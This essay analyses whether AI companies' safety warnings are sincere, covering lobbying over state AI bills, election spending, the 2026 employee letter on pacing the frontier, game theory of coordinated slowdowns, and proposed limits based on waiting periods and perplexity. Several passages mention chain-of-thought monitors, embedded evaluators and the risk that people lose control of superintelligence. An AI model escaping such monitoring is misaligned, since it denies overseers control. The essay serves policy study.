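AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Dagens PS. This movement is also ambiguous, but it suggests that warnings don't reliably make investors richer.

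### Asking for regulation and supporting a bill

A company risks little by calling for regulation in general. It looks responsible, and Congress may never act. Supporting a bill is better evidence that a company's warnings are sincere when the bill has already been written, would bind the company itself, and would require something the company doesn't already do, and when the support comes early enough to affect the vote.

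In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. The following year California's legislature considered SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation.

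Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After lawmakers made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill, and so did Musk, although he runs xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

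OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the capture explanation as LeCun presents it. Open-model advocates strongly opposed the bill because it could have made developers responsible for what other people did with their models. If OpenAI and Google had wanted a law that hurt open rivals, they would have had good reason to support this one.

OpenAI's opposition to the bill also counts against the explanation that the warnings are sincere. A company that feared catastrophe and had asked for binding rules could have supported the bill or proposed a better one. OpenAI's preference for federal law is reasonable in principle, since fifty different state laws would be a nuisance. But no comparable federal bill was about to pass, so in practice the alternative was no binding rule.

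Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53, shortly before it passed in 2025, but OpenAI didn't. Anthropic already published a safety framework, as the law requires, so it gave up fairly little by supporting the bill. It would have given up more by supporting a law that specified what the framework must contain.

In 2026, OpenAI publicly supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that Anthropic publicly opposed. The bill would have protected developers from liability for some of the worst disasters, provided they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disasters intentionally or recklessly. A company can truthfully say it supports a safety bill like this one, even though the bill may reduce its legal risk from causing a disaster.

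Critics accuse Anthropic of weakening bills too. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* repeats claims that the company lobbied against mandatory safety plans, independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs. It also mentions an accusation that Clark falsely said New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. The bill he was discussing covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training.

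If Anthropic wanted to burden its smaller rivals, Clark would have had little reason to complain about a bill on their behalf. But a large company that wants a weaker law may find it useful to speak for small ones. Opposing a clause doesn't prove bad faith, since some clauses are badly written. To judge the company's motives, we would need to know whether it offered a workable replacement that bound it just as much.

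In September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which would apply to OpenAI itself. But the call commits OpenAI to little until the company supports specific wording. Amodei's legislative proposals in November were more detailed, though they had no bill or sponsor in Congress at the time.

### Money in elections

People in the industry fund both sides of this argument. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

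In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was less than half a percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so it cost the company much less than delaying a successful model would. But it was meant to help bring about stricter rules, some of which would apply to Anthropic.

Brockman gave his money personally, and OpenAI isn't responsible for everything its president does. His donations also fit the company's official position, if both he and OpenAI want one national law to replace many state ones. But if opponents of state laws succeed first and Congress then passes nothing, OpenAI will face less regulation even though it asked for regulation.

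### What regulatory capture usually means

LeCun fears that AI companies will capture regulators to get strict rules that crush their rivals. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, worried more about rules that are too weak. The researchers asked them what capture would look like in US policy on general-purpose AI, which companies were trying to influence that policy, and how.

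The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals too much at the expense of others. They most often described these ways of exerting influence:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying and similar activities | 13 |
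| Academic capture: influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: policymakers defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing news coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many interviews mentioned each channel, not how well any of them works. Seventeen experts are too few to represent the whole field, and they were describing what they had seen or suspected. Still, their account fits SB 1047 better than LeCun's does, because most of the large companies wanted less regulation in that case.

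None of these channels requires anyone to lie. An Anthropic researcher who sincerely fears extinction and explains that fear well to a senator helps set the agenda. The senator may learn something true and still hear too little from people with other worries. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding, so officials depend less on the companies to explain the technology.

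### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Some critics think warnings of extinction benefit the companies by drawing attention away from current problems. In response to the 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers wrote that companies' choices were already causing harm, such as the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data and the concentration of power. A law about superintelligence does nothing for someone whose employer uses a biased hiring program, and a company may prefer to discuss a future system because nobody can sue it over that system yet.

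One reply is that people can worry about both catastrophe and AI's immediate harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

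We can't tell from a few headlines what years of such coverage would do. Legislators' time is also limited, and a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. But in California, at least, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophe, in the same month that he signed laws against deceptive election deepfakes and the use of actors' digital replicas without their consent.

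## Could the companies slow down together?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of rival AI companies published a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without necessarily halting development. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but weren't asking anyone to do so yet. Their reasons were that AI might soon automate AI research and that no company or country would want to slow down alone.

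### Who signed the letter

A copy of the list from that evening has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff contributed 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. By the next day the total was 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines. Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith and Marcus Williams also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

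Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared an early count of signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three companies together. These shares are rough, partly because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of Google, which makes DeepMind's share look too high. The headcounts also include recruiters and salespeople, who may never have considered signing. If a third of Anthropic's employees did technical work and provided nearly all its signatures, almost 30% of its technical staff would have signed.

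People also signed for different reasons. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

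Signing probably took less courage than resigning, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories signed anonymously.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of "softpedaling" for writing that a much better future was possible but "not guaranteed". He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once. He also thought readers could take phrases such as "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, when some signatories meant extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice, because stronger wording would have attracted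 fewer signatures.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler objection. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### The assurance game

Whether Sinofsky is right depends on what each company would do if its rivals stopped. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. But Amodei and Demis Hassabis said in January that they would prefer a pause if everyone joined it. Game theorists call a situation an assurance game when each side prefers restraint if the other side is restrained too.

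For example, suppose two companies are deciding whether to slow down, and one of them values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both to slow down, and the worst is to slow down alone. Let p be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. So the company should slow down only if:

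**4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3**

Two companies could both want to slow down and still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will slow down, the expected value of slowing down is 2 and that of racing is 2.5.

Verification can solve this. Suppose inspectors visit the rival, never mistake a real slowdown for a fake one, and catch 80% of fakes. If they find no cheating, the chance that the rival has really slowed rises from 50% to 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6), so the company should slow down too. If they caught only half of the fakes, the chance would rise to exactly two thirds, which isn't quite enough.

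Quick detection also reduces the harm from trusting a dishonest rival. If the company could discover the deception and resume racing soon enough to get 1.5 instead of 0, a one-in-three chance that its rival was honest would be enough to justify trusting it.

Agreement is harder with more companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all racing, each has four rivals. If each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 66%, just under the threshold. This assumes that a single company racing would ruin the agreement for everyone, which is too pessimistic if that company is far behind.

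Inspectors can't help if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed. Suppose slowing together is worth 4 to a company and racing while its rival slows is worth 5, perhaps because the winner expects to take most of the market. Only a penalty greater than 1 would then make slowing the better choice. Companies can't easily impose penalties on each other, so a government would probably have to do it.

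### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. The evaluators would verify whether companies were keeping to an agreement, and governments could penalize those that were not.

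In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The most specific restriction would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Amodei also wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed, Lotz reports.

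A wait is easy to understand, and it would give people time to study each model before it affected the next. But someone has to decide when a model is finished and whether it "advances the frontier". A company could keep a model officially in training while its researchers used it every day, or release a large improvement as several updates that each seemed too small to count. It could also describe capability research as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own wait. Evaluators inside the company could catch many of these tricks, but only if the company let them see how its researchers use the models.

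### Pachocki's limits on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that companies agree on limits based on measurements of the models themselves, and not cross those limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One of these measurements is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen before, so a lower score is better.

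He published OpenAI's own scores as a first step. They are for the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, we can convert each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
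|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects major new abilities |

Slight rises in the probabilities come with enormous changes in ability. Pachocki said nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This is a good argument for a general limit, because a company can't write a test for an ability it hasn't imagined. Pachocki also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could help produce so many advances in pretraining, so quickly, that monitoring couldn't keep up.

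Unlike a waiting period, perplexity doesn't require an inspector to know how much of the research AI systems did, because the score measures the result. It may also work better than a limit on computing power, since much recent progress seems to have come from using computing power more efficiently.

But perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their score. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built something close to GPT-5.2.

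A limit would also tempt companies close to it to cheat by making their models look worse, whereas they normally want their models to score well. A company could leave some code out of pretraining, pass the test, and teach the model the missing material afterwards. Inspectors would have to check the training data and the later stages of training as well as the score.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data, but most companies have neither. Researchers could instead measure errors per byte of text and test every model on the same new material.

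Anthropic hadn't published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote in late November. He urged it to publish them, but acknowledged that securities law might make this risky during the quiet period after its listing, which ends on 14 December. Anthropic prefers to set limits using tests of what models can do, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative to perplexity.

Pachocki suggests that companies might cross the first limit once they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he doesn't say exactly what the successor would have to achieve or who would check it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he also hasn't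 proposed a number or date for the first limit.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, Altman and Greg Brockman went further than Pachocki by arguing in OpenAI's essay for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. They would apply these limits even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. They also want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

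Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same. Altman added on X that this was "not a natural position" for him, but that he loved people more than technological acceleration, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

Altman and Brockman give no number for the limits, which could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". People become more capable when they have better AI tools, so a company could argue that each new model raises the limit for the next one. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there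 are no limits". His description is fair in that the essay sets no definite limit, but the essay does publicly commit OpenAI's leaders to the idea that a company could succeed at alignment and still have to stop.

| Proposal | Measure | Enforcer | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Time between finishing a model and using it to build better ones | The government, if Congress agrees | Call the model unfinished, or the work safety research |
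| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other tests, then progress in monitoring | Not specified | Make the base model look worse and improve it after pretraining |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Intelligence relative to people, with perplexity as a guide | Not specified | Interpret "sufficient safeguards" or "human capabilities" generously |

A law could combine these proposals by limiting perplexity and requiring a wait before each new model helps with research. This would make it harder for companies to exploit gaps in either rule.

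### Competition law

US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If five AI companies promised each other not to release better models for a year, customers might pay more for older ones, and a court could treat the promise as a cartel agreement even if the companies made it out of sincere fear.

In July, Altman said the main difficulty was slowing down in a way that wouldn't look like collusion or let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors, according to Inc. Russia. By September he thought companies could start giving the public more confidence in their safety without waiting for an exemption from competition law, The Free Press Journal reports. He is probably right about measures each company can take alone, such as hiring an auditor or writing a safety case, but agreeing to hold back products is legally much riskier.

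On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, and called on them to admit embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". So it may make a federal lawsuit less likely, but it can't change competition law, under which states and customers can also sue.

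A law that imposed the same limit on every company would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. This is a good reason for them to ask the government to act even if they already agree that they should slow down.

### Companies that don't want to slow down

Mowshowitz noted that no xAI employees signed the July letter. At Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed it, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web.

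Zuckerberg thinks pacing goes too far, so proof from inspectors that his rivals had slowed might not persuade him to follow. If he sees their restraint as a mistake, he would also see it as a chance to get ahead. A voluntary agreement works only among companies that want it, and its members would have to decide how far ahead an outsider could get before they abandoned it.

Xiaomi, DeepSeek and other developers of open models could be harder still to include. Their models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so if the leaders stopped for six months and open developers continued at full speed, anyone might then be able to download the world's best model. But open developers might also slow down, since they learn a lot from the leaders. How much they would slow is one of the most important things to find out before a long pause.

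### China

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would hold back just because American companies did, The Next Web reports. The signatories largely share his worry, so they asked for an international effort. Ball thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China, and that other countries would follow.

Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to deny it advanced chips. This could work if export controls keep Chinese companies far enough behind for American ones to slow down safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a larger lead similarly lets a team take more care. But China may not want to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Stronger controls make the United States less dependent on China's cooperation, but they also give China less reason to cooperate.

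In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, citing the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Anthropic said that the leading companies would all need to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can count missiles because they are large objects. Inspectors could also count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a researcher can discover a better training method without a visible change in either.

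Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told *Scientific American* that he didn't consider Anthropic's proposal a genuine call to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accepts the warning but argues that Anthropic understated how hard the technology will be to control.

In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't limit what AI either country builds.

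### The US government

The Trump administration has argued that international rules would hold America back in its competition with China, but it has restricted American companies when a model alarmed it. In summer 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. The government can evidently hold back a model, but it hasn't published clear rules for when it will, so companies can't rely on it to treat their rivals the same way.

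Slowing AI could also be expensive for the government and for voters. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. A president who agreed to a long slowdown might have to explain a fall in people's pensions, and voters would not see any disaster the slowdown had prevented.

Congress may be more willing to act after Democrats take control in January 2027. Until then, companies can share measurements and let evaluators in, which would make a later law easier to enforce. By early December, OpenAI was allowing embedded evaluators in some form, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

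The companies can cooperate quickly when doing so doesn't put any of them behind its rivals. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in breaking codes. Better encryption makes each company safer whatever its rivals do, so none needed to trust the others before signing.
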